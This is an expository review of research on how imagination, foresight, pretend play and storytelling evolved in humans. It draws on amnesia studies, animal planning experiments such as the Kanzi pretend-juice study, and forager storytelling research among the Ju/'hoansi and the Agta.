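Suppose a woman is planning to hunt deer with her brother tomorrow. She remembers seeing deer at a pool last week. She also remembers a pig escaping up a gully near the pool years ago, and her brother hurting his ankle this morning. She combines these memories and imagines approaching the pool from the far side, the deer bolting up the gully, and her brother waiting there with a spear because he can't run. Everything in the scene comes from her memories and general knowledge, but the event has never happened.

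Suddendorf and Corballis compare the abilities this takes to the parts of a theatre production. The stage is working memory, where she holds the pool, the gully and her brother in mind while knowing that she is sitting by a fire. The playwright combines these elements and can put one thought inside another, as when she imagines her brother wondering whether she has missed. To give the actors minds, she has to predict what her brother will do and recognise that she will be hungry tomorrow although she has just eaten. The set requires some grasp of time and of how objects behave, so that the imagined spear doesn't pass through a tree. A director tries out different versions of the scene and judges how likely and desirable each is. An executive producer provides the self-control to sharpen the spear tonight instead of going to sleep. Finally, a broadcaster tells her brother the plan.

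These abilities also let her practise the throw she expects to need. Suddendorf and Corballis know of no other animal that deliberately practises for a specific event it anticipates. She can also prepare for the deer running the other way by asking a cousin to guard the second path. In *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, Bulley adds creative innovation to the things foresight supports. This seems right, since anyone trying to make a better spear has to imagine one that doesn't exist yet.

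Foresight also has drawbacks. It takes effort, it is often wrong, and it brings the knowledge that one will die. Suddendorf and Corballis think that even a small net advantage would have been enough for it to spread. They cite a calculation by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that a variant which raises fitness by 1% spreads from 0.1% of a population to 99.9% in just over 4,000 generations, or about 100,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Foresight therefore had plenty of time to spread, although nobody has measured its advantage.

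Children's development fits the idea of several separate abilities. Children start to pretend in their second year, but cannot accurately say what they did yesterday or will do tomorrow until they are about four. But a theory with so many components is hard to refute, because a missing component can explain any animal's failure on a test of foresight.

### Imagining with a damaged hippocampus

If remembering and imagining depend on the same system, damage to that system should impair both. The obvious candidate is the hippocampus, a structure deep in each half of the brain that is essential for remembering events. Surgeons removed much of it from H.M., the best-known amnesic patient. When asked in 1992 what he would do the next day, he answered "whatever is beneficial".

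In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested this systematically by comparing five amnesic patients, whose hippocampus was damaged on both sides of the brain, with ten healthy people. Each participant imagined ten scenes. Seven were commonplace, such as a beach, a museum or a pub, and three were events that might happen to the participant, such as something next Christmas. The researchers asked participants to invent something new rather than describe a memory. They then scored each scene for richness from 0 to 60, using the details in the description, the participant's own ratings and a scorer's judgement. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy participants 45.1.

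The patients' main difficulty was spatial. They scored 2.4 for references to where things were, against 5.3 for the healthy participants, and they were more likely to report separate images than a whole scene. *From memory to prospection* reports that some patients, when asked to imagine an exotic beach, could picture only the sky. Yet they found the task no harder than the healthy participants did, and rated their sense of being there no weaker. To test whether the problem was thinking of what belongs in a scene, the researchers gave one patient suitable pictures, sounds and smells, but his scenes did not improve.

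Brain scans of healthy people also show an overlap between remembering the past and imagining the future. In 2007 Donna Rose Addis, Alana Wong and Daniel Schacter showed volunteers a noun for 20 seconds and asked them to think of either a past event or a possible future one. The volunteers pressed a button once they had an event in mind and spent the rest of the time filling in details. The left hippocampus was active while they searched for either kind of event, and the overlap in brain activity became much greater as they filled in the details. But searching for a future event also involved the right hippocampus and parts of the frontal lobes that searching for a memory did not. In later experiments, researchers took people, places and objects from volunteers' own memories, shuffled them and asked the volunteers to imagine a future event containing the new combination. *The role of the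 hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reports that the hippocampus is consistently active when people invent scenes, especially when they recombine material they already know.

Overlap in a scan is weaker evidence than the effect of an injury, because one region can do different jobs at different times. The evidence from injuries is also mixed. One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy participants despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, looked for a similar case and found Jon, who had also lost half the volume of each hippocampus. In both men the remaining tissue was still active, which may be why they could imagine scenes. Researchers disagree about another patient, H.C., who lost hippocampal tissue early in life. *From memory to prospection* describes her as unable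 to generate future events, while *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* contradicts this in its title.

Such patients help test two theories of what remembering and imagining share. Schacter and Addis think people imagine the future by recombining details of their past experiences. Hassabis and his colleagues think both remembering and imagining involve constructing a scene whose parts are arranged in space. On the first theory, amnesia would leave the hunter without her memory of last week's pool. On the second, she would still know what pools and gullies are like but could not put them into one landscape. P01's case supports the second theory, since he could build rich scenes without being able to recall the events of his life.

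Recombination may not need the hippocampus. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*, asked patients with hippocampal damage how events might have turned out differently, in tasks that did not depend on their own memories. The patients did about as well as healthy people, and could take an event apart, add new elements and change the order of what happened. Working out an alternative course of events and picturing it as a scene seem to be partly separate abilities, so a storyteller might need the hippocampus more for the setting than for the plot.

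### Worms, grapes and spare tools

In 2007 Suddendorf and Corballis found no convincing evidence of mental time travel in any other animal. The strongest candidates were scrub jays, North American birds that hide food and come back for it. The jays prefer fresh worms to nuts, but they choose the nuts if they hid the worms so long ago that the worms will have rotted. They therefore keep track of what they hid, where and when. When another jay watches them hide food, they later move it, but only if they have stolen food from others, which suggests that experience of stealing lets them foresee theft.

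Suddendorf and Corballis point out that people can know where and when they were born without remembering it. Memories also fade, so a jay might treat a faint memory of a worm as a sign that the worm is too old, without recalling hiding it. Young jays vigorously hide all sorts of objects well before they start to retrieve any, which suggests that much of the behaviour is instinctive. The psychologist Nicola Clayton and others who work with jays also cautiously call the birds' memory "episodic-like".

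Tool saving by apes is harder to explain by instinct. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and offered the apes two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, which they could take into a waiting room and bring back an hour later. On average, the apes took a suitable tool and brought it back in 7 of 16 trials, and one orangutan did so in 15. The two most successful apes also did better than chance when they had to wait overnight.

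But the same tools worked every time, so the apes might have learned only that those objects were good to keep. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule this out by giving other apes a grape for bringing back the right tool, without letting them use it. These apes did worse, but Suddendorf and Corballis note that two of the four never brought the tool back, so they never learned that they would get a grape for it. The other two did exactly as well as two of the apes in the main experiment.

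A more general objection is that the apes probably wanted grapes throughout, so they may not have been planning for a future desire. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, animals can act for the future only to satisfy a desire they have now, so an animal that isn't thirsty will not prepare for thirst. If so, a hunter who has just eaten but still sharpens her spear is doing something no other animal can do. *Innovative multi-material tool use in the pant-hoot display of a chimpanzee* argues that later studies of birds, monkeys and apes have contradicted the hypothesis. In one of the best known, from 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues kept jays overnight in one of two rooms, and the birds learned that only one provided breakfast. When the jays could hide food in the evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast, which looks like planning for tomorrow's hunger. Sceptics can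 reply that evolution would have equipped jays with special learning rules for hiding food in particular.

In 2020 Suddendorf and Clayton, who had been on opposite sides of this dispute, published an experiment together with several other researchers. New Caledonian crows saw an apparatus containing food, chose one of five objects five minutes later, and could use the apparatus ten minutes after that. The right tool depended on which apparatus they had seen. The crows chose correctly and ignored tools that had worked before, so a habit of keeping one good tool does not explain their choices. But the crows presumably wanted the food from the start, so the result does not count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

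### A tube with two exits

Planning for one future event is easier than planning for two that cannot both happen. Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf designed a test of this in 2016 using a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The experimenter drops a reward into the top, and it falls out on the left or the right. The only way to be sure of catching it is to hold a hand under each exit. Four-year-olds usually do this from the first trial, while two-year-olds rarely do. Apes mostly cover one exit. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* reports that elephants, tested individually, perform much like two-year-olds.

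In *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) report that five of the 14 apes and monkeys in their experiments covered both exits at least once, but all five later went back to covering one. Redshaw and Suddendorf think an animal that understood why two hands guarantee success would have kept using them.

The test may be unfair, because an animal has to invent an unfamiliar gesture as well as imagine two outcomes. TuranKucuk and Kibbe (2024) make the same distinction for children, between thinking of possible actions and thinking of possible events, and conclude that three-year-olds struggle mainly with the actions. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, tested how much the gesture matters by using two parallel tubes. When two rewards fell at once, one from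 each tube, chimpanzees covered both exits in only 24.4% of trials, so the gesture itself is hard for them. When a single reward could fall from either tube, they covered both exits in only 3.4% of trials, so uncertainty seems to have added to the difficulty.

Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023), in *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, replaced the gesture with one they had first taught the animals. Each of 15 chimpanzees had two pieces of food, each on its own tilting platform, and a human competitor dropped a stone through a tube above them. If the stone hit a platform the chimpanzee was not holding steady, the food rolled away. With a straight tube, the stone could hit only one of the platforms, while with a forked tube it could hit either. The chimpanzees steadied both platforms in 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one. When they steadied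 only one, they kept all the food 86% of the time with the straight tube but 47% with the forked tube, which suggests that they could predict the stone's path through the straight tube but not the forked one.

Redshaw and Suddendorf object that the chimpanzees steadied both platforms in half the trials when there was no need to, so the behaviour does not require reasoning about possibilities. On the first trial, the two tubes produced almost the same result. A chimpanzee could also have thought "I want this piece and that piece" without thinking "the stone will fall here or there". A second exit may just have drawn its attention to the second piece.

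In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) concede the point about attention. They answer the other objection with an earlier experiment, in which chimpanzees stopped searching once they had found food in the first of two boxes. Animals that simply wanted the contents of both would have gone on to the second. But the reply also reports that chimpanzees did not choose as though they understood the difference between a piece of food that was certainly in one place and a piece that was only possibly in another.

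Another experiment makes it harder to claim that chimpanzees cannot pass the original kind of test. In *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually-exclusive possibilities and collective context strengthens this behavior*, Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues dropped a single piece of food into an upside-down U-shaped tube. More than half the chimpanzees covered both ends on their own, without training in that gesture, and they did so more often when they had a partner. The researchers had expected individuals to cover only one end, and pairs to do better by taking an end each. Because there was only one piece of food, the chimpanzees could not have been trying to keep two. However, they came from the Ugandan sanctuary where Engelmann and colleagues had worked, so some may have had practice at similar tasks. A chimpanzee might also put a hand under each opening just because there are two openings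 and it has two hands. Redshaw and Suddendorf admit that the same could be true of some children who pass their test. The gap between apes and four-year-olds now looks smaller than it did in 2016, but the tube test alone probably cannot show how much of it remains.

### Thinking and telling

Corballis later changed his mind, and in *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* (2019) he argues that imagination is ancient and that the ability to share it sets humans apart. His strongest evidence comes from rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, so their firing order traces its route. The cells can also fire in sequence for routes the rat took earlier or has never taken. Rats can also learn a series of smells, then pick out the second from last in one setting and the fourth from last in another. They do much worse at this when a drug suppresses the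 hippocampus.

Corballis changed his interpretation of the behaviour of a chimpanzee named Panzee. She watched somebody hide objects in the woods outside her enclosure and, up to 16 hours later, pointed to the right symbol on a keyboard and directed a person who knew nothing about the hiding to the spot. In 2007 Suddendorf and Corballis said she might know where an object was without remembering anyone hiding it, as people know where their keys are. By 2019 Corballis took her behaviour as a sign of mental time travel and of an ability to communicate about something that was not in front of her.

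On this view, language evolved to express thoughts that our ancestors already had. Corballis supposes that they first acted out events in mime, then shortened the mimes into conventional gestures, and eventually relied on speech. The pressure to do so came during the Pleistocene, whose start he dates to about 2.8 million years ago, as people spent more time away from their sources of stone and had to coordinate over longer distances.

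Chomsky's account is almost the reverse. He thinks merge, his operation for combining elements, appeared in a single step shortly before our species left Africa, 50,000 to 80,000 years ago by his reckoning. It may have begun in one individual, whom he calls Prometheus. Since merge improved thought first and communication only later, it would have helped Prometheus even with nobody to talk to. Because merge is so simple, Chomsky and his co-author Robert Berwick see no need for a long series of intermediate stages.

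Corballis better explains why people talk so much about absent things, but he has trouble explaining the structure of language. In his account, language inherits its recursion, the nesting of one unit inside another, from imagination. If imagination is ancient, other animals should show some recursion too. But a rat's imagined route is a sequence with nothing nested in it. In 2007 he and Suddendorf found little if any evidence of recursion in animals, and dismissed a claim about starlings because the birds could have solved the task by comparing the numbers of rattles and warbles. Corballis says that imagination expanded greatly in the human line. If recursion came with that expansion, then part of what makes human thought special is new, which brings his view closer to Chomsky's.

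Chomsky's single step, merge, leaves a different gap. It could let somebody think that a deer will run up a gully where a pig once ran, but it would not supply the memory of the pig, the mental picture of the gully or the patience to sharpen a spear. He and Berwick accept that whatever merge does not explain about language must have evolved some other way. If the evidence from rats and crows holds up, much of what merge does not supply is far older than our species.

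That would also mean that Gabora's first step, recall without a reminder, began before *Homo erectus*, the species she and Donald credit with it. Rats seem to have at least an automatic version of it, since they mentally run through routes they are not taking. *Homo erectus* might have added control over recall, or the ability to act out the result for others.

*The Ape That Lived to Tell the Tale* (Garcia-Pelegrin, Wilkins and Clayton, 2021) argues that storytelling depends on understanding other minds as well as on mental time travel, because listeners have to imagine themselves in the teller's place while keeping the teller's experience separate from their own. Once the hunter's brother can do this, he can picture tomorrow's hunt himself and tell her that the gully has flooded.

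## From pretend play to invented stories

The hunter and her brother are discussing something they expect to happen. A story can also be about something nobody expects, such as a deer that talks, and whoever invents it has to suppose something they know is false. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks people first practise this in childhood, by playing pretend. In his view, creative thought usually begins with a supposition. A scientist supposes that a hypothesis is true to see what would follow, and a composer supposes that the melody goes up instead of down. A child who holds a banana to her ear and talks to her grandmother is supposing that the banana is a phone. If such practice makes adults more inventive, and inventive adults find more food and raise more children, natural selection will favour children who like to pretend.

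### Having ideas and judging them

Picciuto and Carruthers, in *The Origins of Creativity*, start from a common two-phase model of creative thinking, in which people first generate ideas and then explore them by testing, developing or rejecting them. They argue that other animals are capable of each phase but rarely, if ever, combine the two.

A moth that hears a bat goes into a tumbling flight that the bat can't predict. Its brain probably picks movements partly at random from a limited set, and Picciuto and Carruthers doubt that a jazz musician's improvising is very different. One experiment they cite does suggest a difference, because good improvising seems to need attention as well as chance. Guitarists who had to count backwards by sixes while improvising kept the beat and stayed in key, but their solos were rated less creative. The moth also produces novelty only when escaping, and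 the Australian butcherbird, which improvises from a large stock of song fragments, does so only when singing.

Exploring is easier to see in crows. One New Caledonian crow spent over a minute studying some meat it could not reach. It then pulled up a string to get a short stick, used that to fetch a longer stick from behind bars, and used the longer stick to get the meat. The crow had to resist going straight for the food and work out the steps in advance, but each step followed from the one before, so it did not need unusual ideas. The best evidence of an animal both coming up with unusual ideas and exploring them comes from a chimpanzee named Belle, who knew where an experimenter had buried food. Whenever she dug it up, the dominant male bit her and took it. One day she dug in a spot with no food, waited until he pushed her aside to dig there himself, and ran to where the food was buried.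 She may have imagined several tricks before choosing one. Picciuto and Carruthers consider this evidence suggestive but not solid.

Picciuto and Carruthers conclude that humans differ mainly in being inclined to generate and explore ideas about anything. Language doesn't explain this inclination, because being able to express endless new thoughts doesn't give anyone a reason to have them. Painters who lose language through brain damage may also keep painting as creatively as before. A larger working memory would help people judge ideas but not produce them. Picciuto and Carruthers largely accept Gabora's distinction between free association and analysis, but want to explain why people so habitually follow free association with analysis.

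Pretend play would give practice in both. The child with the banana has to think of an unusual use for it, ignore what she sees, and continue the game in a way that makes sense. Children start to pretend at about 18 months without being taught, and Picciuto and Carruthers regard pretend play as universal. Kittens may also be pretending when they stalk a toy, but they don't pretend to fly or to be dogs.

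### Does pretending make people creative?

There is little direct evidence that pretend play makes people more creative. Children whose play was more imaginative tended to do better on later tests that asked for many different ideas. In another study, children who had just been playing were more creative in an unrelated task than children who had been copying. Autistic people usually pretend less as children, and in some tests they produce fewer new ideas. Picciuto and Carruthers acknowledge that each result has another explanation. One underlying ability could produce both pretence and creativity, and playing might put children in a better mood. They suggest a sharper test, which as far as they knew nobody had tried. People who pretended more as children should find it easier as adults to name the colour of a printed word when the word spells a different colour, because that also requires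 ignoring the obvious response.

Haggerstone (2017), in *Language, Fantasy & Storytelling*, considers the theory unsupported. He relies on a 2012 review by the psychologist Angeline Lillard and colleagues, who found no persuasive evidence that childhood pretence makes people more creative. He thinks the studies fit better with the idea that pretend play is a by-product of some other ability that creativity also uses.

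Picciuto and Carruthers reasonably reply that a behaviour all toddlers take up spontaneously needs an evolutionary explanation. But creativity need not be that explanation. They reject the idea that pretence teaches social roles, because a child must already know what a cook does to play at being one, and pretending to be a superhero teaches little about ordinary life. They also reject the idea that pretence teaches children to understand other minds, because infants in experiments seemed to understand other people's false beliefs by about the age at which pretending starts. Other laboratories have since had trouble repeating several of those experiments, so this second idea is more plausible than it seemed.

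The archaeology also fits their account less well than they thought. They see no general creativity before *Homo sapiens*, which they date to about 150,000 years ago, and describe earlier stone tools as unchanging for hundreds of thousands of years. But Paige and Perreault found that stone tools grew more complex after about 600,000 years ago, which suggests that earlier humans were inventing things too.

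In Haggerstone's own theory, storytelling helped creativity evolve. He thinks our ancestors fantasised for pleasure and liked to share interesting things before they had full language. Language let them share their fantasies, and the most useful and entertaining ones became stories. These stories gave each group its own myths and some of its vocabulary, and eventually appeared on cave walls. Haggerstone argues that fantasy could have made creativity an everyday activity because it is so easy and enjoyable, though philosophers have often dismissed it as too easy to be creative.

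This theory has the advantage of including an audience. A storyteller can see when people are bored, and so has more reason than a daydreamer to drop a dull idea. But Haggerstone designed the theory to explain a gap of some 60,000 years between the appearance of language and widespread creative behaviour, and the African finds have filled much of that gap. Fantasy also leaves no remains, so his claim that it came before language is a conjecture.

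### Kanzi's imaginary juice

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether an ape can keep track of something that isn't there. Kanzi, a 43-year-old bonobo who lived at a research centre in Iowa, could communicate with people by pointing to more than 300 symbols. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?*, the idea for the study arose from Bastos's meeting with Kanzi in 2023. He used his symbols to ask for chasing and tickling, and she and another researcher pretended to chase and tickle each other, which he seemed to find very entertaining.

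Kanzi first watched an experimenter pour real juice into one of two cups. When she asked "Where's the juice?", he pointed to the correct cup in all 18 trials. In the main test, she pretended to fill two empty transparent cups from an empty transparent jug, pretended to pour one back, and asked the same question. Kanzi pointed to the cup that should still have contained juice in 34 of 50 trials, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). Guessing would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time. Kanzi received no reward for either choice in these trials, so rewards could not have taught him the answer.

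To check whether he believed that the cup contained real juice, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and an empty one that they had pretended to fill, and asked which he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. They then repeated the main test with an imaginary grape and two jars, and he pointed to the correct jar in 31 of 45 trials (68.9%). Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* quotes Bastos as saying that the third experiment removed her remaining doubts.

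In Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026), Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who studies animal cognition in Vienna, says that scores below 70% are to be expected because animals are easily distracted in such tests. But general inattention is a poor explanation, because Kanzi scored 98.6% and 99.3% on the ordinary, rewarded trials that the researchers mixed in, according to ScienceBlog's *The bonobo who can pretend*. Kanzi may have found imaginary food harder to follow, or just less interesting.

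He may also have been following a simpler rule. Daniel Povinelli, a biologist at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, suggested to Scientific American that Kanzi might have chosen the cup the experimenter had not just touched. The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez suggested to Science Media Centre Spain that if Kanzi had learned that the right cup was the one with something in it, he might have picked the one nobody had tipped out, in case it held something. The test with real juice excludes neither rule, because Kanzi could see the juice. A test that might exclude both would have the experimenter touch one empty cup and then pretend to fill the other. The cup with the imaginary juice would then be the last one touched, and nobody would have tipped out either cup. If Kanzi had chosen correctly in both this test and the original pretend-juice test, neither rule would explain his success.

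Michael Tomasello, a psychologist at Duke University, makes a different objection in PBS's *Can apes play pretend?*. He argues that picturing juice going into a cup is not the same as keeping up the pretence that it is there. He would want to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour something before being convinced. Kanzi died in March 2025, so nobody can now try this with him.

Kanzi's upbringing makes it hard to generalise from him to other bonobos. Learning symbols might have helped him understand the questions, or given him an ability that other bonobos lack. The psychologist Miquel Llorente compares him to a human genius, who shows what a species is capable of but not what its average member does. The primatologist Richard Wrangham, however, expects most great apes to do what Kanzi did, and young female chimpanzees sometimes carry sticks as though the sticks were babies. Bastos and Krupenye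 conclude that apes can represent pretend objects, at least if raised among people, and that the ability probably dates back 6 to 9 million years, to the common ancestor of humans and bonobos. The second conclusion is less certain, because it depends on the assumption that training revealed an ability Kanzi would have had anyway.

If the result holds up, keeping an imaginary object in mind is not uniquely human. But Picciuto and Carruthers claimed only that no other animal takes up pretend play about all sorts of things in natural circumstances. Kanzi followed a game a person had started, and the study did not show him starting one. The result even supports their view that humans differ more in inclination than in basic ability. They would still have to explain why such an old ability led to so little pretending in other apes. They suggest inventiveness may not have been worth having until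 working memory and self-control had improved.

### From mime to fiction

Boyd thinks people told true stories long before they made any up. The sequence he set out in 2018 begins with abilities that many animals share. They can understand an event, such as who is chasing whom, remember it and use what they saw, and rearrange its parts in imagination. The experiments on rats, crows and apes provide good evidence for this stage, but even chimpanzees communicate very little about anything beyond the here and now.

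Mime made that possible. Boyd, like Donald, credits *Homo erectus* with sharing information this way. The hunter could come home and act out the deer bolting up the gully for people who had not been there. Language let her be more exact. She could say which gully it was, that this happened yesterday, and that the deer did not come back. With true narrative, she could connect such statements into an account of who did what and why, and her listeners could learn from events they had not seen. Fiction came last, when people combined narrative with their old inclination to play. Stories could then include things that had never happened, such as a deer talking.

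Accounts of the mime stage are mostly guesswork. In *Storytelling, behavior planning, and language evolution in context*, the ethologist Glen McBride imagines how it might have started. After a spectacular hunt, the leader of a group gives a signal that means play, and the others stop rushing to the food and watch. He then directs his hunters as they act out the hunt, with their weapons and the dead animal as props. McBride argues that this required no new skills, which may be true, though a hungry group must have found it hard to wait for the meat.

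*The Social Brain Is Not Enough* goes further than Boyd and argues that storytelling came before language and helped to produce it. It starts from a point Boyd accepts, that stories can work without words, as in mime and silent films. But people who watch silent films already have language and a lifetime of stories to help them, so the films are weak evidence of what our speechless ancestors could understand. Mime also can't easily show when something happens. A mimed hunt could be yesterday's, tomorrow's or imaginary, and so could a hunting scene in a cave. To tell stories about the future, people would have needed at least a gesture that meant "not yet".

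Boyd's view that fiction came after true narrative is also open to question. Children pretend well before they can reliably report their own past, and Haggerstone puts fantasy before language. Children's development may not follow the order of evolution, and a child pretending with a banana isn't yet telling a story. But people may have been inventing events in play long before they could give a good account of real ones, in which case only the telling of fiction came late. Plans don't fit neatly into the sequence either. The hunter's account of tomorrow's ambush isn't a true narrative, since nothing has happened yet, but she means to carry it out, so she isn't telling fiction.

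### Other minds, childhood and fire

A storyteller also has to judge what her listeners know. The hunter would have to tell a visitor where the pool is, but not her brother. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and feel. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues argue that listeners need it too.

Estimates of when theory of mind evolved range from millions to tens of thousands of years ago. Mithen attributes it to an ancestor we shared with other apes about 6 million years ago. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen is certain of it only from about 33,000 years ago, because of the lion-man, a carved figure from a German cave that is part human and part lion. He reasons that whoever made an impossible creature could think about their own thoughts. By that reasoning, the apparent part-animal figures on Sulawesi would move the date back to at least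 48,000 years ago, and the ability could be older. Baron-Cohen doesn't regard cave painting in general as proof, because some autistic people are fine artists but find it hard to infer other people's thoughts.

Evidence from living apes offers some support for Mithen's date. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, defend an experiment in which bonobos pointed to hidden food more often, and sooner, when a human partner did not know where it was. This looks like telling somebody something they don't know, which is a minimal requirement for storytelling. But *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* objects that the bonobos had learned during training that a partner who saw the food being hidden would give it to them even if they didn't point. They may have learned when they needed to point to get food, without thinking about what the partner knew.

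Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues argue that understanding other minds made stories possible. Lauer (2022), in *Language, Childhood, and Fire*, largely reverses this order. He thinks our ancestors already understood that others act on purpose, and that sharing stories taught them that others also have beliefs and values of their own. Both could be right if simple stories required only a little understanding of other minds and then improved that understanding.

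Lauer, who studies literature, names three preconditions for shared stories: language, a long childhood and fire. He thinks language developed gradually over at least half a million years, and one of his reasons is that Neanderthals had hearing and vocal anatomy close to ours. During a long childhood, fathers, siblings and grandmothers help to look after a child. They have to tell one another what the child needs, and the child has to learn what to expect from each of them. Children also know much less than the adults around them, which gives the adults something to tell. Hearths became more common within the last 400,000 years and gave people somewhere to gather and talk after dark.

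The anatomy and the hearths are well documented, but their connection with storytelling is not, and Lauer calls the subject speculative. Neanderthals are the hardest case for him. They had fire and probably some form of speech, so if only our species told elaborate stories, childhood would have to explain much of the difference. Lauer cites studies of teeth suggesting that Neanderthals grew up faster than we do. But in 2017 Antonio Rosas and colleagues described the skeleton of a Neanderthal boy from El Sidrón in Spain who had grown at about the same pace as a modern child. Neanderthals also built rings of broken stalagmites about 350 metres inside Bruniquel Cave in France, some 176,000 years ago. Lauer imagines them telling stories as they went in, but the rings show only that they could work together by firelight on something with no obvious practical use.

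## Why storytelling may have been favoured by selection

Fires and long childhoods may have given people the chance to tell stories, but storytelling takes time that could be spent sleeping or mending nets, and listeners who believe an invented story may act on false information. Explanations based on selection therefore propose a benefit to the listeners, the tellers or the whole camp that outweighed these disadvantages. Alternatively, storytelling may have had no benefit, and people may enjoy stories only as a by-product of mental abilities that evolved for other tasks.

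### Practice and instruction

One proposal is that stories let people practise for risky situations safely. Someone who meets a leopard may not survive to learn from it, but hearing how a cousin escaped one carries no risk. The same applies to feuds and love affairs. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues think listeners can learn in this way from experiences they may never have. If so, stories should mostly be about situations that are risky to learn about first-hand, and people who have heard many stories should handle such situations better. Most stories are about trouble, but that may be because trouble holds people's attention, so it doesn't show that anyone learns from them. Checking whether people who have heard many stories handle trouble better would be a stronger test, but it would require comparing how people act when they are in trouble themselves.

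Scalise Sugiyama (2017), in *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies*, emphasises knowledge more. People who live by hunting and gathering need to know a great deal about animals, plants, weather and terrain, and can't discover enough of this on their own by early adulthood. Several anthropologists have reported that foragers rarely teach. Scalise Sugiyama replies that these researchers overlooked stories because they were looking for something like Western lessons. In a story told by the Koyukon of Alaska, the short-eared owl once dropped a birchbark basket of fish and had to dive again and again to get it back. The basket is invented, but a child who remembers it can recognise the owl by its repeated dives. Aboriginal Australian myths follow ancestral beings from one named place to the next, so listeners learn about routes and landmarks in desert they have never seen.

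Storytellers also behave like teachers. They face their listeners, exaggerate their voices and gestures, repeat themselves and check that people are following. A Gitksan informant in Canada described a grandmother who would stop and claim to have forgotten a place name, apparently to see whether the children knew it. On this theory, listeners gain most, and tellers gain indirectly if the listeners are their children and grandchildren. If the theory is right, stories should cover the recurring problems of foraging life, as Scalise Sugiyama's examples do. However, she chose them from a very large literature and did not test what listeners remembered. Lauer cites stronger evidence, a survey of more than 50 forager cultures in which stories mostly passed on general knowledge, although readers can find a lesson in almost any story.

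### Talk by day and by firelight

Stories may also benefit a group by holding it together. In *Embers of society*, the anthropologist Polly Wiessner (2014) compared what the Ju/'hoansi, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, talked about by day and by night. She used notes she had taken in 1974, for another purpose, on 174 conversations at two camps in Botswana. Each conversation involved at least five people and lasted more than 20 to 30 minutes. According to the Los Angeles Times (2014), 122 of them took place by day.

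*Firelight talk of the Kalahari Bushmen* (2014) reports that by day, 34% of conversations were complaints, criticism and gossip, 31% were about food and other economic matters, and 6% were stories. At night the figures were 7%, 4% and 81%. Wiessner also had people retell and record 68 firelight stories she had first heard in the 1970s. Their subjects include hunts, fights over meat, murders, affairs and truck breakdowns, and they often involve people the listeners know or have heard of. Wiessner thinks the stories teach listeners how marriage, sharing and other institutions work. The stories also remind people of partners up to 120 miles away who have promised them food and shelter in hard times.

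The large difference between day and night suggests that storytelling takes very little time from the search for food, since people can do little useful work after dark. Many North American peoples had rules against telling stories by day or in summer, which Scalise Sugiyama attributes to the same practical concern. But a habit that interferes so little with finding food could also persist with little or no benefit. The conversations also cannot show that stories made the Ju/'hoansi more cooperative, because both camps told them and the same evenings included singing and dancing. The pattern does seem to be widespread. According to Peaceful Societies, a University of North Carolina at Greensboro website, Wiessner also looked at records of 60 hunter-gatherer societies and found that night was the main time for stories of the supernatural.

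### Rice and reputation among the Agta

Smith, Schlaepfer and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and the evolution of hunter-gatherer storytelling*, tried to measure the benefit of storytelling directly. They propose that stories solve coordination problems. Two families may both be willing to share food but hold back because neither knows what the other will do. If everybody has heard the same story about sharing, each family knows the rule and knows that the others know it too. The theory predicts that camps with better storytellers will cooperate more.

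Smith and colleagues worked with the Agta, who live mainly by fishing, hunting and gathering on the Philippine island of Luzon. Three elders told them four stories. In one, the male sun and the female moon fight over who should light the sky, prove equally strong and agree to take turns. The researchers see a message of sexual equality in this story. In another, a winged ant tries to befriend a bird, a wasp and a butterfly, who all turn her away, and then returns to the other ants, who welcome her as their queen. The researchers list social equality among its lessons, but making her queen fits that lesson poorly. The researchers also classified 89 stories from seven forager societies and counted about 70% as being about social behaviour.

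Smith and colleagues asked 297 people in 18 camps to name the best storytellers. Then 290 adults played a game in private. Each player saw photographs of up to ten camp-mates and received one token for each person shown. A token was worth 125 grams of rice, roughly a meal, and the player could keep it or give it to someone in the photographs. Players kept 62.6% of their tokens on average, but they gave away more in camps where people had named a larger share of their camp-mates as good storytellers. That share ranged from 3% to 21%, and each additional percentage point was associated with giving away another 2.2% of the tokens. This implies a difference in giving of about 39 percentage points between the lowest and highest camps, although with only 18 camps the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 69.

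The measure of storytelling has a weakness: nobody compared the storytellers of one camp with those of another, so a camp's score depended on how many people its members named. In the least forthcoming camp, 62.5% named nobody. People who like their neighbours may both name more of them as good storytellers and give them more rice. The result held in 11 camps when Smith and colleagues allowed for how often people met, but people can meet often without liking one another.

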